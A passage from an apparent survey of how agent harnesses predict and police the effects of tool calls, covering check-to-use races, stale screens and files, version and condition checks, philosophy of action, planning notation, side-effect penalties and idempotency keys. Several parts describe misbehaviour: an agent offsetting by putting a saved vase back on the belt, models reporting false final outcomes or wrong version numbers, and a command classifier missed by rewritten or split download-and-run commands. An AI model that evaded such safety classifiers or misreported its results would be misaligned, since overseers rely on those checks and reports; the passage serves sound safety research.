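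The 50 commands in the last row, which came from 14 of the 39 skills, are less alarming than they sound because all of them fell into the general class that Taneja and Weber use for shell commands with no more specific match. None belonged to a more severe class than the documentation contained. Taneja and Weber selected skills whose documentation included at least one more specific type of action, so 34.7% isn't an estimate for skills in general.

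Here, a classifier assigns the type of effect from the command's text. Taneja and Weber, who work for the company that makes the classifier, did not measure what each command changed. A command can fall into the general class because it is ordinary or because the classifier fails to recognise it. In a separate test with disguised or rearranged versions of known actions, the classifier recognised an average of 52% across eight kinds of rewriting. It missed all three cases in which one command downloaded a program and a later command ran it, since neither command does both.

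## When the world changes between the check and the action

A harness can read the build file, the variables and the links correctly and still be wrong about what a command will do, because any of them may change before the command runs. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, define it as a flaw in which a program checks that an object has some property, then acts as if that were still true when it no longer is.

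### Check, change, use

Suppose an agent has to book a meeting room for Thursday at 14:00.

| Time | What happens | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent reads the calendar and finds the room free | Check |
| 10:00:04 | A colleague books the room | Change |
| 10:00:07 | The agent's booking call runs | Use |

The result now depends on the booking service. If it rejects overlapping bookings, the agent gets an error and can choose another time. If it accepts them, two groups will turn up at the same room.

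Bishop and Dilger, who studied attacks on Unix programs, give two conditions for a race that an attacker can exploit: there must be an interval between the check and the action, and during that interval someone untrusted must be able to undo what the check established. Nobody attacked the agent here, though. The same failure can happen by accident when a colleague, a background program or a second agent makes a change at the wrong moment.

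An effect-based policy can fail in the same way. Let s be the state at the check and s′ the state in which the call c runs. The policy E gives the wrong answer if

E(s, T(s, c)) = permit, but E(s′, T(s′, c)) = forbid.

The prediction T(s, c) may have been perfectly accurate, but it describes a state that no longer exists.

### What the classical remedies guarantee

The most direct remedy is to combine the check and the action in one indivisible operation. The agent sends a single request to book the room if it is free, and the service allows no other booking between the two steps. Similarly, a program on Linux can request that a file be created only if nothing exists at that path. A combined operation guarantees that the condition holds when the action happens, but only if the service can check that condition. For example, the booking service can't make a reservation depend on a flight that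 an airline's system might cancel.

A program can also keep an open handle to an object, such as a file descriptor for a file, instead of looking the object up by name twice. If a harness opens settings.json, inspects it and then writes through the same descriptor, nobody can redirect the write to another file by changing a link. Another program may still edit the file's contents after the inspection. In the calendar example, a permanent room number would ensure that the agent books the room it looked at, but not that the room is still free.

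With a version check, the service gives each record a number that goes up whenever the record changes. The agent's write includes the number it read earlier, and the service refuses the write if the record's number has changed since. The service has to compare the numbers and write in one indivisible step, or the record could change between the comparison and the write. A successful write then shows that nobody changed that record between the agent's read and its write, though other records may have changed.

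Databases also use locks, which keep other programs from changing a record between the read and the write. Locks work only if every program that might change the record respects them, and they make other programs wait.

### Why agents leave longer gaps

A conventional program often checks a file and opens it within a few milliseconds. An agent usually has to wait for the model to reason in between. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found an average of 6.51 seconds between taking a screenshot and acting on it (range 3.18 to 13.23 seconds). The interval can be much longer for a file the model reads early in a task, because the text stays in its context and may influence a call dozens of steps later.

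The calls also go to separate tools, such as a calendar, a code repository and a payment service. These tools have no common lock, so the agent can't keep all three from changing while it decides what to do.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example measured with two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs services under common control. A bad update had left several services on a faulty software image. Agent A had to find and repair them, while agent B had to make a trial copy of one. A listed the services before the copy existed. B then read the faulty image and built the copy from it, and about two seconds later A repaired the original. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty image. The two agents never wrote to the same object, so giving each its own objects to change would not have prevented this.

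Locks would prevent this, but an agent might hold them for minutes, and because it tends to read far more than it needs, it would also lock more than it needs. The usual alternative is to let all the agents proceed and restart any that meets a conflict, which throws away minutes of model work. It also requires holding back writes until the end, which a live cluster can't do. On ten workloads in which agents competed for the same objects, Lyu and colleagues found that locking was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after another. Restarting was 0.93 times as fast as running them in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

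Their system notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the model then decides whether the plan needs repair. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn, with correctness within 5%. But unlike a lock, it relies on the model's judgement, and one inexpensive model misjudged whether a notification mattered in 5% of trials.

### The first two studies

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first dedicated study of these races in agents. Its test set, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office settings, each of which needs at least two tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong examined the reference sequence of calls for each task by hand and labelled 56 tasks as vulnerable, meaning that one call reads something and a later call relies on it being unchanged. The agent ran mainly on GPT-4o.

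They tested three defences. The first rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The second uses GPT-4o to flag in advance which pairs of tools could form a race, then watches for those pairs as the agent works. The third merges such a pair into a single tool, so that the model doesn't reason between the two steps.

| Defence | What they measured | Before | After |
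|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting requests | Vulnerable plans, out of 66 | 55 | 53 |
| Merging tools, in the Slack setting | Average gap between the two calls | 1.70 s | 0.07 s |
| All three together | Runs with a vulnerable sequence | 12% | 8% |

The automatic detector found 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference sequences and 14% in the sequences the agent produced. It used only the tools' descriptions, while the human labelers also considered the request and the plan.

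These figures measure opportunities for a race, not how often anything changed during the gap or what damage followed. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, and was presumably counted differently.

Lilienthal and Hong call the merged tools atomic, or indivisible, but the two operations still run one after the other, and another program can easily book a room in 0.07 seconds. Merging the tools makes an accident less likely, but only the booking service can rule it out.

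In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use web browsers. They observed on the Forbes home page that an advertisement can load where an agent is about to click, so the agent opens the advertisement instead of the article. They then ran ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. In some cases the layout changed while the agent was deciding, in others a price or stock level changed, and in the rest a one-time code or a puzzle expired.

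All ten agents failed when prices or other data changed and when something expired. Three coped with the layout changes because they act on a particular element of the page, whereas the other seven click at screen coordinates. An element reference works much like a handle, so the agent presses the right "Buy" button even if the button has moved, but it also presses it after the price has risen from $500 to $700, above the user's $600 limit.

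Jiang and colleagues then added a monitor that records changes to the page while the model reasons. Just before the agent acts, the monitor cancels the action and alerts the user if it has recorded any relevant change. With one of the agents, the monitor stopped every failure in ten runs of each of the 14 cases, while a warning in the model's instructions made no measurable difference. The monitor can also interrupt the agent for harmless changes, such as a new advertisement elsewhere on the page. The page can still change in the roughly 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click. To close this gap, they suggest that browsers accept an action together with a condition and carry it out only if the condition still holds.

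*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, July 2026) surveyed 39 papers and counted only these two on time-of-check to time-of-use races. Rashidi relates the problem to a broader habit of checking an authorization once and trusting it from then on. The same habit affects permissions that outlast their task and plug-ins that stay trusted indefinitely after a single approval. He acknowledges that his search was not exhaustive. It did not include Xu's study from April, and related work such as *CoAgent* treats the problem as one of concurrency, not security.

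### Outdated screens and files

More recent tests better show how often agents act on old information. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 100 desktop tasks and estimated from screen changes that 17.4% of its steps were stale, meaning that the action was valid when the model chose it but not when it ran. Comparing the screen with the earlier screenshot just before each click, as Xu had proposed, reduced the share to 12.2%. A small model that Su and colleagues trained to monitor the screen continuously reduced it to 8.3%. The agent's success rate rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%, so many of the stale steps probably did no lasting harm.

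On 49 tasks with moving web pages, the check before each click lowered the success rate from 39.5% to 33.3%, because comparing pixels can't distinguish a routine refresh from a change that matters. The continuous watcher raised it to 44.2%. Neither method helps if the page changes faster than the model can reason, since every action is then out of date before it runs.

Files can also change after an agent reads them. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) gave agents 40 questions to answer from a folder of documents and changed the relevant text just after the agent had read it. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right answer for the current text in 20 cases, GLM 5.2 in 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 24. A short alert naming the changed file raised these scores to 26, 23 and 31. All three models got all 40 right with a system that records which file and version each piece of text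 came from, and updates or removes the text when the file changes.

In this test, the system received notice of changes through the tool that made them. A deployed system would have to monitor the whole file system to catch edits by unrelated programs. Even if the model's information is current when it decides, a file can change before the write.

### Which changes should stop a write?

A version check closes that last gap for a single record, but it also rejects writes after changes that don't matter. For example, an agent may try to publish a data snapshot that has passed validation. If someone has added an audit note since the agent read the record, the version number has gone up and the service rejects the write, although publishing would still be safe. A condition check instead tests, as part of the write itself, whether the snapshot is still valid and unpublished.

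Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared version checks with condition checks on 16 operations in a PostgreSQL database, making a change just before each write took effect. Version checks refused the write after 80% of the harmless changes, and condition checks after none. The 80% reflects the test's design, in which four fifths of the harmless changes touched the record in question. Neither method let through an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers specified.

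When a change fell between a separate check and the write shortly after it, unsafe writes occurred in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. When changes came at random times, the separate check allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with up to 66.0% without a check. Keeping the gap short therefore protects well against randomly timed changes under those conditions, but not against a change that falls inside the gap.

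Condition checks catch only the hazards their conditions cover. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their conditions left out, such as an approval that expires, and the checks missed all five. Version checks caught the three that altered the record, but missed the two that changed something elsewhere in the database. In one of those, the agent deletes a file just as a new job starts to depend on it. Adding the condition "if no job refers to this file" to the deletion didn't help when the two operations overlapped. The condition worked only once the deletion and the program that registers new jobs both had to take the same lock first.

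The version number also has to come from the harness rather than the model. When the model supplied it, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes wrote a number other than the one they had seen, and that number could happen to match the new version. When the harness recorded it, there were no unsafe writes.

A refusal should also include the condition that failed and the current value. When the models received only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record, they retried the unsafe write after 48.2% of refusals. When they received the failed condition and the current value, they retried it after 1.6%. These were small open models, so larger ones may behave differently.

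Checks that run when an agent writes also miss agents that only read. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a test in which one agent wrote a support ticket twice, while a second read the first version and passed this outdated information to the next agent. No check ran because the second agent wrote nothing to the shared records. Taking a lock before reading prevents this, but an agent that can't get the lock has to drop its operation. In another test, one agent edited a text and another reviewed it, and both write-time checks and locking discarded the reviewer's change in every session.

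## Which consequences belong to an action

Even if the harness knows the whole state and nothing interferes, the states before and after a call differ in more ways than anyone could list. When an agent switches the shop to a dark theme in config/settings.json, the file gets a new modification time, the disk has slightly less free space and the website turns dark. A customer may then leave because the text is hard to read. An effect-based policy must specify which of these changes count as the call's effect. Philosophers argued about the same question for human actions long before AI agents existed.

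### One action under several descriptions

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagines a man moving his arm up and down to pump water into a house's supply. The water is poisoned, so he is also poisoning the people who live there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* adds other possible descriptions, such as that he is making a funny shadow on the rock behind him. All of these can describe the same action, but it is intentional under only some of them. Anscombe's test is to ask "Why are you doing that?" If the man replies that he didn't know he was doing it, the action is not intentional under that description.

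She also considers a man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. By her test, the poisoning is not intentional if he answers this way, though she also asks whether people can settle what they intend just by saying so. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that we intend every consequence we foresee, which would make the poisoning intentional.

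*Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001) reprints Davidson's example from 1963. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson holds that the man did one thing, which has four descriptions. A description of an action can stretch to include more and more of its consequences. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect. In Davidson's version, only the description stretches, because the man has nothing more to do once he has moved his finger.

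On this view, a report of what someone did can be true and still omit the consequence that matters most. It also matters whether the report is about what happened or what the person intended. Oedipus married Jocasta, who was his mother, so he married his mother, but it doesn't follow that he did so intentionally. Similarly, if an agent wrote to the shop's settings file and that file was a link to the common one, the agent wrote to the common file, whatever it was trying to do. An owner can therefore apply a rule against changing the common file without deciding whether a language model has intentions.

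Intention would be too narrow a criterion for such rules, since owners also want to prevent damage that nobody foresaw. Causation alone is too broad. Davidson says there is no clear limit to how far a description can be stretched, so his view doesn't tell a rule writer where to stop.

### Goldman's alternative

Alvin Goldman argued in 1970 that the man at the switch performs several acts, because flipping a switch and turning on a light are different properties that a person can have. *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), a set of course notes, gives arguments for and against this view. Suppose John pulls a trigger and kills Smith. Pulling the trigger caused the gun to go off, but it sounds wrong to say that killing Smith caused the gun to go off. If these were the same act, they would have the same effects. A defender of Davidson can answer that the second statement is odd but true,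 since the killing consisted in pulling the trigger.

Goldman's supporters also point out that John killed Smith by pulling the trigger but didn't pull the trigger by killing Smith. Nothing can stand in a one-way relation to itself, so they conclude that the killing and the pulling are different acts. Their opponents find it strange to count one finger movement as a very large number of acts.

Goldman calls the relation between such acts generation, and he distinguishes four kinds:

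| Kind | Example from the course notes | What connects the two acts |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Flipping a switch and turning on the light | The first act causes the light to go on |
| Conventional | Moving a chess piece and checkmating someone | A rule of the game |
| Simple | Jumping 18 feet and outjumping Jim | The fact that Jim jumped only 15 feet |
| Augmentation | Going for a run and running at a certain speed | The second is a fuller description |

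Davidson and Goldman disagree about how many acts there are, but they can agree on everything the finger movement caused. A log with one entry and four descriptions could therefore hold the same facts as a log with four linked entries. Goldman's classification is still useful for tool calls because it separates causes from conventions. When an agent clicks a button marked "I accept", the click may conclude a contract. A list of changed files and records might show only that a value went from "no" to "yes", and a reader would have to know the rule to see that the company now owes money.

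### How planning programs describe effects

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, so it needs an explicit description of what each action does. One notation for these descriptions is the situation calculus, a logic that John McCarthy introduced in 1963. In *Actions*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) define do(a, s) as the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. This resembles T(s, c), except that a situation is a possible history of the world, while a state is a snapshot of it.

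STRIPS, a notation from the early 1970s, is simpler. It treats a state as a set of facts and gives each action three lists: preconditions, like those Shseer uses for commands, an add list of the facts that the action makes true, and a delete list of those it makes false. If the preconditions hold in s, the new state is

(s − delete list) ∪ add list.

Lecture slides by Bacchus and Lesperance (2011) give this action for a robot that stacks blocks:

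```text
stack(X, Y)
  preconditions:  holding(X), clear(Y)
  add:            on(X, Y), handempty, clear(X)
  delete:         holding(X), clear(Y)
```

When the robot puts block X on block Y, nothing else can go on Y, so the action deletes clear(Y). But the table always has room, so deleting clear(Y) is a mistake if Y is the table. In STRIPS, an action's add and delete lists can't depend on whether Y is the table, so the designer has to write a second action, putdown, for that case.

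For the settings file, the same workaround would need separate actions for writing to an ordinary file and writing through a link, even though the agent makes the same call in both cases.

Pednault (1989), in *ADL*, offered a language between STRIPS and the situation calculus. It allows conditional effects, which happen only if some condition holds in the state where the action starts. In simplified notation, write(p, t), which writes text t to path p, would have two:

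```text
when p is an ordinary file:   the contents of p become t
when p is a link to file q:   the contents of q become t
```

This describes the call correctly in both the first and third states of the settings example. The planner still needs information about which condition holds, but it no longer needs a different action for each.

### The frame, ramification and qualification problems

The frame problem is how to specify in logic what an action leaves unchanged without writing a separate rule for each fact. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969. A rule that painting a block makes it red does not imply that the block stays where it was. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a designer could need nearly 100,000 rules just to cover the facts that each action doesn't change.

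STRIPS avoids these rules by keeping every fact that isn't on the delete list, which works only if the lists are complete. Labelling a tool "read-only" relies on a similar assumption about everything the label doesn't mention.

This assumption is harder to express in logic than it looks. A natural way is to prefer the outcome with the fewest changes, but that doesn't reliably identify what an action did. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case in which someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots at Fred. Preferring the fewest changes allows an outcome in which Fred dies, but also one in which the gun becomes unloaded for no reason during the wait and Fred survives.

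The ramification problem is how to represent and work out an action's indirect effects. Moving a briefcase also moves the papers in it, but a designer can't list everything a briefcase might hold when defining the action "move". *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (Lin, 2003) uses rules about the world to derive further effects from the ones a designer has stated. For the settings file, one such rule might be that a project's website uses whatever theme its settings file contains. The designer then has to state only the change to the file, and the change to each website follows from the rule.

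The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the preconditions for an action to have its intended effect. McCarthy's example is crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, be unbroken and fit each other, and a reader can always think of another requirement. A file write can fail because the disk is full, another program has locked the file or the network drive has disconnected.

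An effect description therefore holds only within a model. The designer chooses the model's facts and the rules that connect them, and a consequence outside the model does not appear in any of the lists.

### Measuring effects against a baseline

Researchers working on impact measures tried to avoid listing effects. They designed these measures for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high reward. An agent rewarded for crossing a room quickly may break a vase on the way. An impact measure subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward when it changes the world, whatever the change is.

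Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into two parts, a baseline state for comparison and a measure of how far the current state departs from it. At each step the agent receives

reward − β × d(current state; baseline state),

where d is the measure and β sets how much impact matters relative to the task. With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase but still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

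They compared three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its last action. Alexander Turner and colleagues used this baseline in 2019.

For the measure, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability. Let sₜ be the current state, s′ₜ the baseline and S the set of all states. R(x; y) expresses how easily the agent could get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. If the agent needs n steps and its actions have certain results, R is γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor such as 0.99. Then

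d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; y) − R(sₜ; y), 0), summed over every state y in S.

The penalty is the average loss of access to states. Suppose a room contains two vases that the agent can break but not repair. With γ set to 1, breaking one vase puts half of all the states permanently out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both raises it to 0.75. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so after breaking one vase the agent has no reason to spare the other.

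### A vase on a conveyor belt

In one of their test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will fall and break. The agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. After the agent has done so and enough time has passed for the vase to have fallen, the baselines give different answers:

| Baseline | The vase in the baseline state | What the agent gains by breaking the vase now |
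|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Intact, on the belt | Nothing; the penalty rises |
| Inaction | Broken | An end to the penalty |
| Stepwise inaction | Intact, off the belt | Nothing; the penalty rises |

With the inaction baseline, the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. It follows from the formula when γ is below 1. In the baseline, the vase is already broken, so R for that state is 1. If the agent would need four steps to break the saved vase, R from its own state is 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. The formula penalizes the agent for this loss of 0.04 at every step until the vase breaks.

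The starting-state baseline fails in another world, where the belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry person. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so it moves the world permanently away from its starting state. Agents trained with relative reachability and this baseline took the dish off the belt. With either of the other baselines, they left it alone, because the person would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing.

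The stepwise baseline avoids both faults, but on its own it misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two forecasts of what happens if the agent does nothing from then on, one starting from the current state and one from the baseline. The vase breaks only in the first forecast.

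These early experiments used simple learners in small grid worlds, with a perfect simulator to compute what inaction would have led to. In the sushi and vase worlds, agents without any penalty already did well, scoring 0.8 and 0.98, where 1 is the best behaviour. Those two tests therefore show how a penalty can do harm, but they don't show that one is needed. Only a third world, in which the unpenalised agent pushed a box into a corner and scored 0, shows a benefit from relative reachability.

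Turner and colleagues built on the first version of the paper with a measure called attainable utility, which averages how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each of a set of possible goals. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in the revised paper, and both performed well in all three worlds with the stepwise baseline. These results leave open what should count as doing nothing. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash that spills the coffee in the car anyway, so the stepwise baseline would not penalise the agent for spilling it. Similarly, if an agent is halfway through moving a database, stopping might also lose records, so the baseline might not penalise the agent for losing them.

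They also acknowledge that nobody could compute the exact formula for anything much larger than a grid world. The choice of baseline still matters for tool calls. Software that compares a folder before and after a call uses a starting-state baseline for a short period. If a colleague edits a file in that folder while the call runs, the comparison attributes the edit to the agent. Separating the agent's changes from the colleague's requires comparing T(s, c) with the state s would have become over the same period without c. The software can't observe that state because the call did run, so it has to estimate it or run a copy of s without the call.

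### A script that runs later

Suppose an agent saves a script at 18:00 in a folder, and a scheduler runs the folder's contents at 02:00. The script will delete last year's orders when it runs, but immediately after the call, the only obvious change is a new file.

In 1969 Davidson considered when a poisoner killed his victim, and accepted that it was long before the victim died. In 1985 he gave a different answer for Arthur, who destroys an aeroplane by putting a time bomb on it. Arthur's only action was placing the bomb, but "Arthur destroyed the aeroplane" concerns two events, his action and the destruction it caused, so a full answer to when he destroyed it gives both times. By the same reasoning, the agent acted at 18:00, the orders disappeared at 02:00, and before then nobody could truthfully say that the agent had deleted them.

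That is enough for a report written the next morning, but a permission check at 18:00 needs a prediction. The check can derive the deletion from an effect description that includes the scheduler's rule, but a description of the write alone would lead it to predict a new file. The paired forecasts also show the deletion if they include the scheduler and extend past 02:00, though discounting could give it very little weight. With one step per minute and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a permanent loss that begins 480 steps later counts for 0.99⁴⁸⁰, or about 0.8%, of the same loss starting now.

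If a colleague has to start the script by hand, the forecast also has to cover whether the colleague will do so. A rule writer can avoid that by counting the agent's immediate change to what another program will do when it runs. Such a rule would also catch harmless scripts, unless the check can determine what the script does.

### A page request that discloses something

An agent looking up delivery times might request a web page whose URL contains a customer's name and street. "The agent read a page" and "the agent told the site's operator where the customer lives" can both be true of this request. Relative reachability counts the disclosure only if the state includes what the operator has received. In that case, once the agent sends the request, no later call can reach a state in which the operator doesn't have the customer's address.

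The disclosure also depends on the baseline, so it is a conditional effect in Pednault's sense. If the operator already had the customer's address, the request may disclose only that someone is asking about a delivery, a fact the owner might or might not want to protect.

The effect also happens on a different machine from the call. Davidson recounts a legal case in which a man named Thomas fought with another passenger on an Irish ship, and the passenger went overboard and was lost. Thomas appealed his manslaughter conviction, arguing that the Irish court had no jurisdiction because the death did not occur on the ship, but the appeal failed. In Davidson's analysis, the act took place on board and the death in the sea, so the question "Where did it happen?" is ambiguous. A rule about what leaves the developer's machine can apply to the act of requesting the page, but a rule about what the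 operator learns concerns an event that the harness can't detect.

### A message withdrawn too late

Suppose an agent messages a supplier at 10:00 to cancel an order and withdraws the message at 10:05. In between, the supplier reads it and sells the goods to someone else. The chat looks the same as it did at 09:59, so comparing the chat before and after shows no effect. In the situation calculus, sending and then withdrawing a message leads to a different situation from doing neither, because the history is different, but this difference alone doesn't link the sale to the message.

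The sale shows up in a comparison that includes the supplier's stock, but that comparison can't establish whether the message caused it. Under the inaction baseline, the sale is an effect of the message if the supplier would otherwise have kept the goods. If the supplier had already promised the goods to the other buyer at 09:30, the sale is not an effect, because it would have happened anyway. The recorded stock and messages could be identical in both cases, so the answer depends on what the supplier would have done without the message.

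The stepwise baseline assigns the sale to the call that sent the message, if the forecast at 10:00 predicted the supplier's reaction. The withdrawal doesn't cancel that penalty, because by 10:05 the goods are gone whether or not the message is withdrawn.

Knowing what an agent caused does not settle how to describe what it did. In Davidson's example, Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford intentionally. Jones did not shoot Clifford, but Davidson leaves open whether Jones killed him. Likewise, the agent did not sell the goods, even if its message led the supplier to sell them. A rule against selling stock would therefore not cover the message. A rule against causing any loss of stock would require predicting how every recipient will react. A rule against sending cancellations could be applied at 10:00 without such a prediction, but it would also stop cancellations that the supplier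 would have ignored.

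## Repeated calls and lost replies

When the supplier sold the goods, the agent knew that its message had gone out, but after a network failure, an agent may not know whether its call did anything. If it repeats a call c that it first issued in state s, the repeat leads to T(s, c) if the first attempt did nothing, and to T(T(s, c), c) if it worked.

A call is idempotent if making it twice has the same result as making it once, or T(T(s, c), c) = T(s, c). Writing the same text to config/settings.json twice leaves the same file as writing it once, whereas charging a customer €40 twice takes €80. Almost no call would pass this test if the state included every timestamp and log entry. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, compares only the intended effect on the server.

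An idempotent call can still do serious damage. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, treat cancelling an order as irreversible but idempotent, and creating a calendar event as correctable but not idempotent. Repeating an idempotent call late can also do harm. If a call sets the theme to dark and a colleague then switches it back to light, repeating the call undoes the colleague's change.

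### A payment whose confirmation is lost

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer €40, and the harness reports a timeout. Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, a blog post from the payments company Stripe, lists three points at which such a call can fail. If the client never connected, it can safely try again. If the connection broke while the service was processing the charge, or after the service had finished but before it replied, the client can't tell whether the charge went through.

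| What happened | What the agent sees | Right next step | Cost of the wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service charged the customer, and the reply was lost | A timeout | Don't charge again | The customer pays €80 |
| The service never made the charge | A timeout | Charge the customer | The shop isn't paid |

A better model might guess more accurately whether a call that timed out took effect, but it receives the same timeout either way. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes this as a separation between the response channel, which carries what the agent is told, and the effect channel, through which the action changes the world.

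### Operational ambiguity and its two remedies

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, calls this situation operational ambiguity. Let h and h′ be two histories of what has happened, Γ(h) what the interface shows the agent after h, and A(h) the set of next steps that are safe after h. The interface is ambiguous if

Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅.

The two histories look the same to the agent, and no next step is safe in both. Strictly, this argument doesn't cover a service where the agent can look up its earlier charges, because looking them up is safe in both histories.

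One remedy is to reveal the state, so that Γ(h) and Γ(h′) differ. The payment service could offer a list of recent charges or report the status of a particular request. The other is to make one next step safe in both histories, even though the agent still doesn't know which one it is in. For payments, the usual way to do this is an idempotency key:

1. The client creates a random identifier and sends it with the charge.
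2. The service stores the identifier together with the result.
3. If the client gets no reply, it sends the charge again with the same identifier.
4. If the service has already made the charge, it returns the saved result. Otherwise, it makes the charge now.

A key also distinguishes a new purchase from a retry when the rest of the call is identical. A customer who buys the same €40 item twice should pay twice, but the second charge may look exactly like a retry of the first. The client therefore has to give each intended purchase its own key and reuse that key for every retry. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent, the type of action, its content and the time period, so two intended purchases that match on all four would get the same key, and the service would carry out only one.

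The protection has limits that depend on the service. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, a repeat with the same key but different parameters causes an error. In the first version of its interface, Stripe can delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and reusing a deleted key starts a new request. An agent that resumes an interrupted task two days later could charge the customer again. Jena and colleagues warn that a client can't assume a service will respect a key without knowing this beforehand.

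### Changing only the interface

Wang tested both remedies in AFT-Bench, a set of simulated tasks. Each matched pair of runs used the same task, service behind the tool, starting state, failure and model, and differed only in the interface. The richer interface could not add business functions or do the task for the agent, and the harness did not silently repair the weaker one. The models were Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

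| Interface feature | Failure that Wang injected | What it reduced | Reduction, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect-aware calls, such as idempotent or conditional writes | The reply is lost after the action takes effect | Duplicate effects | 56.9 (37.5 to 76.4) |
| Effect-aware calls | A record or permission changes before the action | Unsafe commits | 50.0 (30.6 to 68.1) |
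| Verification of the result | The tool reports the wrong outcome | False final claims | 27.8 (18.1 to 37.5) |

An unsafe commit is an action that takes effect when the agent should have stopped, so the correct result in the second row is often that nothing happens. Wang repeated the effect-safety tests on a real SQLite database. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate effects and three unsafe commits, while the effect-aware interfaces produced neither.

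The benefit of verification depended on the model. It reduced false claims by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek, but had no effect for GPT, which already reported outcomes cautiously. GPT also gained less from the protection against duplicates. By contrast, every model could resume an interrupted operation, but only when the interface supported it. Wang caused the failures deliberately, so the figures measure how much an interface helps after a failure, not how often failures happen in practice.

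### What happened and what the software observed

A lost reply is one of several ways an agent's records can differ from the world. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes these differences with an effect history, which lists what happened separately from what the agent's software observed. The entries for what happened cover attempts, their external effects, and effects caused by other people. The entries for what the software observed mark each attempt as "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". In the example, "unknown" describes only the software's knowledge of the charge, which either happened or didn't.

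They define eight anomalies, which are patterns that a safe history should not contain, and group them by cause:

| Cause | Anomaly | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown outcome | Duplicated effect | One intended action takes effect twice |
| | Missing effect | The task finishes without an effect it needed |
| | Orphaned compensation | The software reverses an action that may never have happened |
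| Structure of the task | Residue | An effect survives after the task is abandoned |
| | Premature effect | An effect happens before the decision it depends on |
| | Contaminated effect | A lasting effect relies on one that the software later withdraws |
| Contact with others | Conflicting effects | Two agents change the same thing, and the result depends on the order |
| | Phantom compensation | The software reverses an effect, but someone else's reaction to it remains |

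The first group covers the three risky responses to an unknown outcome: repeating the action, assuming it worked, or reversing it. Suppose the €40 charge never went through, and the harness receives no reply and issues a refund. The customer then receives €40 that the shop never took. Trofimov and Novikov count a blind refund as an anomaly even if the charge did go through, because the software had no evidence of the outcome when it acted.

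In their example for the second group, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and, to save time, books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but together they exceed the budget, so the agent abandons the trip. It cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight. Cancelling the hotel is a compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one. A compensation doesn't erase the history, and it may fail. Some actions, like the flight booking here, have no compensation.

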